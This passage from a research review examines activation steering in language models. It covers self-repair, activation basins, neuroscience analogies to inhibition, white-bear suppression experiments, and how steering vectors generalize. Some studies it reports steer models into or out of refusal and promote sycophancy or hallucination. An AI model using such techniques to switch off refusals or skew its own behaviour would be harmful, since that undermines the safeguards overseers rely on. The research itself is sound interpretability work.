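The response is linear only between doses of 1 and −1. Beyond full reversal, most responses levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on the line. Once the compensating response levels off, it cancels a smaller share of the steering as the dose grows. Patrawala and colleagues similarly found that a layer's ability to correct began to fade once the previous layer's output was more than twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why steering often requires very high strengths, which in one earlier study reached ten times a feature's highest normal activity.

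This could give promotion an advantage in practice. Someone who promotes a concept can keep increasing the strength until the counterweights level off. Gated removal stops at zero, which is often within the normal range, so the counterweights may still offset their full share. Subtraction can go further, but then it risks promoting unrelated words and making the text incoherent. The advantage would come from the limit on removal, since a strong push in either direction can exceed what the counterweights offset. None of these studies tested this.

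The dose law also comes from a single task with two possible answers, and the researchers looked only at the token where the model gives its verdict. Their doses changed one or two neurons, while a steering vector usually changes many dimensions of the residual stream. It is unknown whether the same proportional opposition would appear with steering vectors in longer answers.

### Thresholds between basins

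A different account of self-repair predicts that steering has a lasting effect only past a threshold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's layers pull activations toward certain regions, called basins. If steering moves an activation only a short way, later layers pull it back. If steering moves it past the edge of its basin, later layers pull it into the next one. Under the dose law, by contrast, a small push has a small but lasting effect.

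To find basins, the researchers rotated an activation in a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how quickly a later layer's output changed. The output changes slowly inside a basin, because nearby activations move closer together as they pass through the layers, and quickly at the boundary between two basins, where they spread apart. Activations from natural text usually lay in separate basins, while artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one.

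They tested whether this matters for steering by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. Steering can undershoot or overshoot the Chinese basin, so they set the strength separately for each activation, aiming for the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changes most slowly. The table compares this adaptive method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. It shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it belonged to another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to any one language.

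| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages | Other language, Wikipedia | Other language, other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned fixed strength by one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on the other pages. This supports the idea that basins affect what a model writes, but tuning the fixed strength had already achieved most of the improvement. Some of the adaptive method's advantage could also come from its gate, which turns steering off when an activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin.

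A threshold affects suppression and promotion alike when the boundaries are equally far away, but they often aren't. Among English, Chinese and Greek, the English basin was by far the largest. An activation deep inside it would need a larger push to leave than one in the Chinese basin. English should therefore be harder to suppress than Chinese, and the difficulty of suppression would depend on the concept. This fits Srivastav's findings that steering toward English is easier than steering away from it and that some models drift toward English after random changes. But Finlayson and colleagues measured success only for steering from English to Chinese, so they didn't test whether English is harder to suppress.

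Thresholds could still be a problem for weak suppression. Reducing a concept's reading by half might leave the activation inside the same basin, where later layers would restore some of the reading. Removing the concept entirely might leave the activation close to a boundary between basins, where small differences between prompts would decide which one it ended up in. Steering toward a known basin avoids this uncertainty because, unlike suppression, it specifies a replacement.

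The same study found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the researchers steered only the first token of an answer to a harmless question into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for later tokens mostly fell into that basin without further steering. The researchers illustrated this with individual examples and didn't report trying to steer a refusal into compliance.

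In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) give more evidence for thresholds. They rotated activations in an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the output. Rotations had almost no effect until they reached a certain angle. This threshold was lower for directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than for mixtures of two such directions.

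The difference was small. In one example with wealth and gender, their fitted curve implies that an equal mixture needs a push about 6% larger than either direction needs alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. Random directions showed almost no difference. Correction may therefore weaken a steering vector slightly more if it blends several concepts than if it isolates one. Their formula assumes that opposite pushes along a direction have equal effects, but they measured only one. They also note that the flat region could reflect general robustness instead of a mechanism that corrects errors.

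The dose law and the thresholds could both be right. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements. If each pair had its own threshold, the average could still change smoothly because the pairs would cross their thresholds at different doses. Ahmad and colleagues also measured contributions to one answer, whereas the threshold work measured movement of the whole activation. Plotting the dose response for individual statements would help show whether averaging hides the thresholds.

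### Recovery while the model is writing

A model can also correct itself in words over a longer answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward concepts unrelated to the question. They promoted a feature for body positions in Llama 3.3 70B and asked it how to calculate a probability. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

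The largest model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the largest model's share of answers with a successful restart from 3.8% to 14.8%. These figures leave out any recovery that the model didn't announce.

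Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering gave the model little to correct and strong steering made it incoherent. Much of the restarting is a response to the off-topic text itself. When given an off-topic beginning, the unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

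McKenzie and colleagues tested only promotion, so their results show that a model can undo an addition as well as a removal. This kind of recovery may be rarer under suppression, because an answer that leaves out a topic may contain nothing that looks wrong, while an irrelevant passage about body positions is easy to recognise as a mistake.

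## What brain inhibition and thought suppression predict, and what models do

Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in language models that oppose a signal more strongly as it grows. The brain has a rough parallel. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, inhibitory neurons make them less likely to, and the activity of the two kinds often rises together. Neuroscientists can silence or stimulate chosen neurons and observe the effect on behaviour, while psychologists have asked people to keep a thought out of mind. Their work leads to several predictions about suppression as a means of control, though some depend on features of brains that language models lack.

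### Four models of inhibition

In the cortex, excitation and inhibition usually stay in balance, and upsetting the balance can harm behaviour. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many of the inhibitory neurons in a song area of adult songbirds badly degraded their songs for 30 to 90 days. The songs then became very similar to the originals again.

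Balance also makes the effect of a push hard to predict. Suppose a group of excitatory neurons has activity E and a group of inhibitory neurons has activity I:

E = 2E − I + 10

I = 2E + u

The excitatory neurons excite both groups, the inhibitory neurons inhibit the excitatory ones, and u is extra drive that an experimenter gives to the inhibitory neurons. Without extra drive, excitatory activity (E) is 10 and inhibitory activity (I) is 20. If u is 2 and inhibition reacts faster than excitation, E falls to 8 and I falls to 18. Stimulating the inhibitory neurons makes them less active because they lose more input from the excitatory neurons than the experimenter adds.

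In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) observed this effect in mice using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The effect appeared over part of the range of light intensities they tried. Silencing also spread beyond the blue light, which fell to half its strength about 0.14 mm to the side of the beam's centre. Neurons went quiet over roughly a millimetre because they had lost input from their neighbours. When the light went off, activity rebounded by an amount that depended on the dose of light. This model predicts that suppressing one part of a network will also change connected parts, and that activity may overshoot when the suppression ends.

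Neighbouring neurons also inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between strong and weak signals. This is called lateral inhibition. Carandini and Heeger (2012), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, review a related model called divisive normalization, in which a neuron's input is divided by the combined input to a group. In its simplest form, the response of neuron i is

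rᵢ = dᵢ / (σ + Σ dⱼ)

where dᵢ is its input, the sum covers every neuron in the group, and σ is a constant that matters mainly when all the inputs are weak. The table gives the responses of two neurons when σ is 1.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Removing the first input more than doubles the second neuron's response, even though the second input is unchanged. Strengthening the second input nearly halves the first neuron's response. The softmax links word probabilities in much the same way. The neuron model therefore predicts that suppressing one signal will strengthen competing signals that are already present, as when suppressing "coffee" produced "tea".

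Inhibition can divide a response or subtract from it. Halving responses of 10 and 2 gives 5 and 1, which preserves their relative sizes. Subtracting 3 gives 7 and 0, because a firing rate can't go below zero, so the weaker response is lost. Ingram, King and Crowder (2019) activated all the main types of inhibitory neuron in mouse visual cortex at once and found that the effect was consistently divisive (*Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*). The closest counterpart in steering is Hatua and colleagues' method, which multiplies a feature by a factor below 1.

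The basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, inhibit movement by default. In *Disinhibition as a basic process in the expression of striatal functions*, Chevalier and Deniau (1990) describe how the basal ganglia's output neurons fire constantly and hold back the centres that produce movement. Other neurons release a movement by inhibiting these output neurons. The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar logic. On this account, suppression should carry over very well to new situations, because anything that hasn't been released stays blocked. The hard part is releasing the right action, and release can't help if that action isn't available.

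Experiments on Bengalese finches fit this model only partly. Fujimoto and Hasegawa, in *Reversible inhibition of the basal ganglia prolongs repetitive vocalization*, blocked activity in the birds' basal ganglia circuit. The birds repeated syllables for longer, but when a song could continue in several ways, the block only weakly affected which syllable they sang next. In these birds, the circuit seems to matter more for ending a repetition than for choosing what follows.

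Research on stopping an action already under way distinguishes global from selective inhibition. In the usual experiment, people respond quickly to a signal but must hold back when a second signal appears. *Stopping speech suppresses the task-irrelevant hand* (Cai, Oldenkamp and Aron, 2012) found that when people stopped themselves from speaking, the motor system also became less excitable for a hand not involved in the task. *Stop the Presses* (Aron and Verbruggen, 2008) found that stopping was more selective when people were told in advance which hand they might have to stop. It interfered less with the other hand, but it took longer. These findings predict that quick, unprepared suppression will have off-target effects, and that avoiding them requires knowing beforehand what to suppress.

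### Silencing and stimulating the same circuit

Researchers often infer what a group of neurons does from what goes wrong when they silence it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can be misleading. Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats keep this skill after permanently losing the motor cortex, yet they performed much worse when a drug silenced a small part of it. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

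The drug and stimulation experiments did similar damage, which is better explained if circuits outside the motor cortex perform the skill and stop working properly when their input suddenly rises or falls. The drug experiment alone would suggest that the motor cortex performs the skill, and the stimulation experiment would seem to confirm this.

Otchy and colleagues tested this explanation in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better known. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is essential for song. After permanent damage to Nif, five birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were nearly normal. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug instead, birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably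 not leaked into HVC.

The researchers destroyed most of Nif on one side in four birds while recording from HVC. HVC activity dropped immediately, and its pattern during song changed. The song was back to normal by the second day and the activity pattern by the third. Much of the pattern's recovery happened overnight, when the birds weren't practising. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability to restore their usual activity recovered in a similar way.

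Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but no information from it, and instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Suddenly silencing either kind disrupts the behaviour, so the disruption doesn't show which kind it was. Ablating part of a language model is ambiguous in the same way, since later layers may fail only because their input has become unusual. This may be why removing the negative weights from Skianis and colleagues' trained model did far more damage than training a model without them. A brain can recover from silencing within days, but a model with fixed weights can't, so any damage from a steering vector lasts as long as the steering does.

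Silencing and stimulating neurons can also lead to different conclusions about what a circuit does. In *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons*, Phillips and Hasenstaub (2016) played tones to awake mice and recorded from cells in the auditory cortex, with and without silencing one of two types of inhibitory neuron. Silencing the first type mainly multiplied the cells' responses. Silencing the second mainly added a similar amount to the response to every tone, which made the cells less selective. The two types therefore seemed to play different roles, but stimulating them revealed no such difference.

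Phillips and Hasenstaub reproduced the disagreement in a simple simulated network. Fairly small changes in baseline activity, firing threshold or light strength determined whether silencing and stimulating led to the same conclusion. This agrees with the view that the sign of an intervention often matters less than its strength and the starting point. An effect of suppression in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of promotion, even on the same neurons.

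Redundancy is another reason suppression and promotion can give different results. *Methods matter*, a review of permanent and reversible interference techniques, describes two brain areas that control eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes move, but destroying either one impairs eye movements only temporarily. Destroying both causes lasting deficits. Similarly, if several directions in a language model can each produce refusal, adding any one of them would make the model refuse, but suppressing only one would not stop it from refusing.

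According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, silencing too much tissue exaggerates the target area's role, while leaving part of the area intact can hide that role. Removing directions from a language model involves the same tradeoff between damaging neighbouring concepts and leaving enough of the target for it to keep working.

### Trying not to think of a white bear

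In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. People could not suppress the thought completely. When the researchers then told them to think of a white bear, they did so more often than people who had received that instruction from the start. This increase after suppression is called rebound. In a second experiment, the researchers told some people to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, which reduced the rebound.

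*Ironic processes of mental control* (Wegner, 1994) explains such results with a theory that suppression involves two processes. An operating process searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process checks for the forbidden thought, which takes little effort but keeps the thought easily accessible. When people are tired, hurried or busy with another task, the operating process weakens while monitoring continues, so the forbidden thought should come to mind more often than if they were trying to think of it.

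Later research supports part of this theory. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined the results of 31 studies. After people stopped suppressing a thought, it rebounded whether or not they had been busy with another task. During suppression, the thought became more frequent or accessible only if they were busy.

Studies of memory suggest the opposite. Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, had people learn pairs of words such as "ordeal" and "roach". In the next phase, people saw only the first word of a pair and had to either recall the second word or keep it from coming to mind, up to 16 times. In a final test on all the pairs, they remembered the suppressed words less well than words from pairs left out of that phase, and more suppression led to more forgetting. The effect also appeared when the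 test used a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter "r", so people had not merely lost the link between the two words.

Attempts to replicate this think/no-think task have had mixed results. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) found no such forgetting in the three experiments they reported in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2021) combined 25 studies in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* and found that healthy people forgot suppressed words more. The effect was small to moderate, and the researchers warned that publication bias may have inflated it.

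The two lines of research are compatible because they use different tasks. The white bear instruction names the thought to suppress, while people in the no-think task see only a cue and never the word to suppress. The white bear studies measure what comes to mind during suppression or soon after it, while the memory studies measure what people can recall after repeated practice. Together they predict that suppression is most likely to backfire when the instruction names the target and offers no substitute, and people are doing another task at the same time.

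### Whether forbidding a word makes it more likely

Two studies tested language models for the white bear effect and reached different conclusions. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used Llama 3.1 8B as their main model. They wrote prompts for 17 concepts. For example, a prompt might ask for a description of an arctic environment with no further instruction, with a request to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept in the model's activations and averaged the classifiers' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

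| Activations used | Absent | Forbidden | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's own tokens, layer 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Concept's own tokens, layer 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| All tokens, layer 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token, layer 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The strong form of Wegner's theory predicts that a forbidden concept will score higher than a mentioned one. The table contains three such cases, but they come from the layers with the largest gap between forbidden and absent, which favours the forbidden condition. At the concept's own tokens, the mentioned concept scored higher at every reported layer from layer 8 onward. The last-token result may come from the wording, since the example ban ends with "white bear" and the example request ends with "in the description". Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept is usually much easier to detect than an absent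 one but somewhat harder than a mentioned one, and that this is not a full ironic effect.

The high scores are also unsurprising because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule out this explanation with bans that only described the concept, such as a ban on large white mammals in arctic regions. Llama's scores, averaged over layers, were then 0.14 for absent concepts, 0.55 for forbidden ones and 0.77 for mentioned ones, and the order was the same for Mistral and Gemma models. But a description still refers to the concept, so these bans don't separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of referring to it.

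The evidence that forbidden concepts affect the finished text is weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that no answer under a direct ban named the concept, but they had excluded answers that broke the ban, keeping 375 of 408. If all 33 missing answers had broken it, the rate would be about 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that didn't refer to the concept. The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than answers to those neutral prompts (a similarity of 0.284 versus 0.275). But a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, gave 0.299, so the small increase doesn't seem to come from forbidding the concept.

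The other study found rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. A typical prompt set a topic such as farm animals, told the model not to mention sheep, and continued with a distractor of up to 1,024 tokens. The distractor was related text, bland filler or repetition. The researchers then measured the probability of "sheep" as the next word and defined rebound as

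log₂ p(word after this distractor) − average log₂ p(word after the longest distractors)

Mann and colleagues interpret the second term as the model's natural tendency to say the word once the instruction has faded. By this measure, most models showed rebound, and they report that longer and related distractors made it stronger.

Their detailed results support this only in part. Related text produced the largest total rebound in five of the nine models. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. The lengths increased in powers of two, so this was probably within a few words. Rebound was therefore strongest just after the instruction and mostly faded as the distractor grew longer.

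The conclusions differ mainly because the studies compare the forbidden word with different things. The invented figures below are base-2 logarithms of a word's probability in a single model.

| | Just after the instruction | After a long distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Word mentioned | −4 | −10 |
| Word forbidden | −6 | −11 |
| Word absent | −14 | −14 |

Mann and colleagues' measure compares the word's log probability after a ban (−6) with its log probability when it hasn't been mentioned (−11), which gives a rebound of 5 bits. Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparison is between the ban (−6) and a mention that doesn't forbid the word (−4), and it shows that forbidding the word made it less likely than mentioning it did. Both results can hold for the same model, because any word becomes easier to repeat just after it has appeared. To show that the ban itself causes rebound, Mann and colleagues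 would need a prompt that mentions sheep at the same point without forbidding them.

The studies also measured different things. A classifier can detect a concept in activations that hardly affect the next word. Some of Mann and colleagues' models, including GPT-2 Small, were also not trained to follow instructions, so "do not mention sheep" may affect them much as any recent mention of sheep would.

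A more useful comparison is between answers to the same question with and without a ban. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 2,500 questions to be answered in one word. Each had an obvious answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and one version of the prompt forbade that answer.

| Answer's probability without the ban | Responses that broke the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
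| 20% to 40% | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The table therefore mainly shows that the starting probability matters for instructions, as it does for steering. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability on about 16% of the questions and lowered it or left it unchanged on the rest. The probability rose on 27% of the questions where the model's most likely answer broke the ban and on 13% of the others. Some of this difference follows from how the two groups are defined, since a word that was unlikely before the ban can only become the model's most likely answer if its probability rises.

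When the forbidden word was the likely answer, attention in the final layer lowered its logit by 1.2 in successful cases and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward block raised it by 9.7 in successful cases and 12.4 in failures. This division resembles the one between heads that suppress copying and the feed-forward blocks that Geva and colleagues studied. In most failures, the suppression was too weak or nearly absent, and only a minority fit the ironic account.

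*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the original white bear task. Prompts told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, though usually still more strongly than unrelated words. Some of this representation remained in the last layer of Claude 3 models, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded to the usual level by then. The newer model could apparently represent the word without becoming more likely to write it. Negative statements about the word, such as that aquariums don't exist, produced little or no comparable difference, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negation.

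These studies support the claim that naming a concept to forbid it leaves it more active than never mentioning it. None of them supports the stronger prediction that forbidding a concept generally makes it more active than asking for it. A substitute may help, as the red Volkswagen did. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses Wegner's theory to explain why a model told not to reveal an answer still writes text that leans toward it. It proposes giving the model a structural plan to follow instead. However, the monitoring process in this explanation is an interpretation by analogy, and a plan could help simply because it gives clearer directions.

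### Where the analogy fails

Most neurons in the brain either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so researchers can silence inhibitory neurons as a group. Language models have no such group. The same component can raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others, and in many models a neuron's effect reverses when its activation turns negative. Switching off a "suppressing" neuron therefore also removes whatever that neuron promotes. The brain studies can't show what removing only the suppression would do in a language model.

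Brains and models also differ in timing. The paradoxical effect in mice needs a loop in which two groups of neurons keep influencing each other, but a transformer passes activations through its layers only once per token. Rebound in the cortex comes from how neurons react when inhibition ends. If someone switches off a steering vector partway through an answer, later tokens can still draw on the altered activations and the text already written, but no part of the model adjusts its excitability to compensate. The forgetting in think/no-think studies is a lasting change in memory, so its counterpart is unlearning through training. It is weak evidence about a vector that stops having an effect once removed.

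For steering, the most important difference is between telling a model to avoid a concept and editing its activations. In ironic process theory, suppression backfires because a monitor keeps the forbidden thought accessible. An instruction puts the forbidden word into the context, where attention heads can copy it. Subtracting a vector adds no word to the context and needs no monitor. Gated removal does check for the concept, but it does so outside the model and doesn't add the result to the residual stream. A model's failure to follow an instruction to avoid a concept is therefore no evidence that suppression by steering will backfire.

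Avoiding the forbidden word doesn't make steering more effective, though. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared the two approaches using 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B described each word under four conditions.

| Condition | Descriptions that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% |
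| Steering away from the forbidden words' features | 55.7% |
| Instruction listing the forbidden words | 91.2% |
| Blocking the forbidden words' tokens | 98.5% |

Naming the forbidden words made the model much less likely to use them, the opposite of an ironic effect. Steering was far less effective, but the version tested was crude. The researchers averaged one feature for each forbidden word and steered against the average at every token, with no gate. They also chose the features that were most active when the model read the words, and such features may have little effect on what it writes.

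The steered descriptions had one apparent advantage, which was that they made the target word easier to guess. Another copy of Gemma had the target word among its ten best guesses for 21.1% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering makes the forbidden words less likely but leaves the related ideas available. A simpler explanation is that many steered descriptions still contained forbidden words, which are on the card because they give the answer away.

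Editing activations can also confuse a model about where a concept came from, because the edit, unlike an instruction, doesn't appear in the prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, added concept vectors to models that process images as well as text, then asked what the image showed and whether anyone had inserted a thought. With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B correctly reported and named the inserted thought in 35% of trials, but in 23% it reported the concept as something it saw. At twice the strength, the rate of these false sightings rose to 51%. They tested only additions, so it is unknown whether subtracting a concept would make a model overlook something in the image.

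## Which kind of steering carries over to new situations, and at what cost

Many steering studies, like the one on inserted thoughts, tested only additions. Others tested both signs but combined the results in one score. These studies show how well steering vectors work on new prompts and what they damage, but not whether promotion or suppression generalizes better. In the few studies that report the signs separately, which generalizes better depends on the behaviour.

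### The same vector on different prompts

Steering often works on some prompts and backfires on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built mean-difference vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which cover a single trait or opinion. They used these vectors to steer Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that fits the trait minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the seven values. A negative slope means the vector moved the model the wrong way.

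Steerability varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some of the variation came from the format. For example, a vector might work better when the answer that fits the trait was option A or "Yes", even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels in the data they used to build the vectors.

Logits have no upper or lower limit, so these results avoid floor and ceiling effects. But a single slope can't show whether the effect came from positive or negative steering. The table gives the gap for three invented vectors that all have a slope of 1.

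| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well in both directions | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works only for promotion | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Works only for suppression | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A whole vector can also point the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, mean-difference vectors had the wrong sign at most layers. Adding such a vector to promote a behaviour would have suppressed it. Researchers comparing promotion and suppression therefore need to check first, on separate data, which sign promotes the behaviour and which suppresses it.

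Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. A vector was more likely to work when the differences between the paired examples agreed more closely in direction, and when it better separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

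Swapping the positive and negative examples doesn't change either measurement. The measurements can therefore show that a vector is unreliable, but not whether it will be better at promotion or suppression.

### New instructions, tasks and languages

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then applied vectors they had built without these instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions were usually easy to steer with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations would be perfect even if every vector's effect were halved, so they don't measure how much of the effect remained.

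The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem for suppression, because people need it most when a prompt makes the unwanted behaviour much more likely. Wu and colleagues' vectors resisted such prompts better than written steering prompts did, but that test covered only suppression.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, changed the task instead. They built vectors for 36 writing styles in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and chose each vector's layer and strength using general questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. They then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models,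 whereas the tweet style became stronger.

Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because one judge rated the general answers and another judge, using a different scale, rated the summaries and emails. Subbiah and colleagues searched only positive steering strengths, so their study covers only promotion.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), Hao, Panda and colleagues tested positive and negative steering and found almost no transfer. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking, then steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 540 questions that resembled ordinary user requests. As the steering strength increased from −2 to 2, the behaviour scores rose only slightly, and neither sign had a clear effect. The scores are averages over nine behaviours, so some individual vectors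 may have worked.

The table shows how much the side effects of three methods grew when Yang and colleagues switched the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All values are relative to the unsteered model in the same language. A judge rated each quality from 0 to 2.

| | Written prompt | RePS vector | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept, English | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
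| Gain in concept, other languages | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Loss of relevance, English | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Loss of relevance, other languages | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Loss of fluency, English | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Loss of fluency, other languages | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Measuring only the concept would have made both vectors appear to transfer almost perfectly. In both models they tested, Yang and colleagues found no form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. Their main experiments used only positive strengths, so these results are also about promotion.

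### Results for each sign

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. For each of seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj built one mean-difference vector and used it with both signs. For each sign, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the same strengths on new questions from the same datasets.

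The steering effects carried over well to new questions. The average change in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The limits on lost accuracy carried over less well. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings kept both their effect and their accuracy on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did.

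To test whether steering carries over to a new subject, Raj built one sycophancy vector from questions about natural language processing and another from questions about politics. Sycophancy here means choosing the answer that fits the user's stated opinion. The table compares vectors built from the same subject as the test questions with vectors built from the other subject. The numbers are changes in probability in the intended direction, so a negative number means that steering had the opposite effect.

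| Model and test questions | Suppression, same subject | Suppression, other subject | Promotion, same subject | Promotion, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, language processing | 0.132 | 0.036 | −0.012 | −0.009 |
| Llama 2, politics | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, language processing | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1, politics | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

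Suppression had a larger effect than promotion in three of the four rows when the vector came from the other subject, but it didn't consistently keep a larger share of its original effect. In Llama 3.1, on the questions about language processing, suppression kept about a third of its effect and promotion kept half.

The starting points could also explain much of the difference in size. If Llama 3.1 gave the sycophantic answer to 97% of the questions about language processing before steering, the same-subject changes of 0.264 for suppression and 0.023 for promotion would be shifts of 2.6 and 1.5 in log-odds. Measured this way, the effect of suppression would be less than twice that of promotion, whereas the raw change is about eleven times as large.

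With hallucination vectors, however, promotion had a slight advantage. On 150 questions about common misconceptions, promotion worked on all four models and suppression worked on three.

Raj also had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge who didn't know which answers were steered rated the behaviour from 0 to 4.

| | Suppression | No steering | Promotion |
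|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

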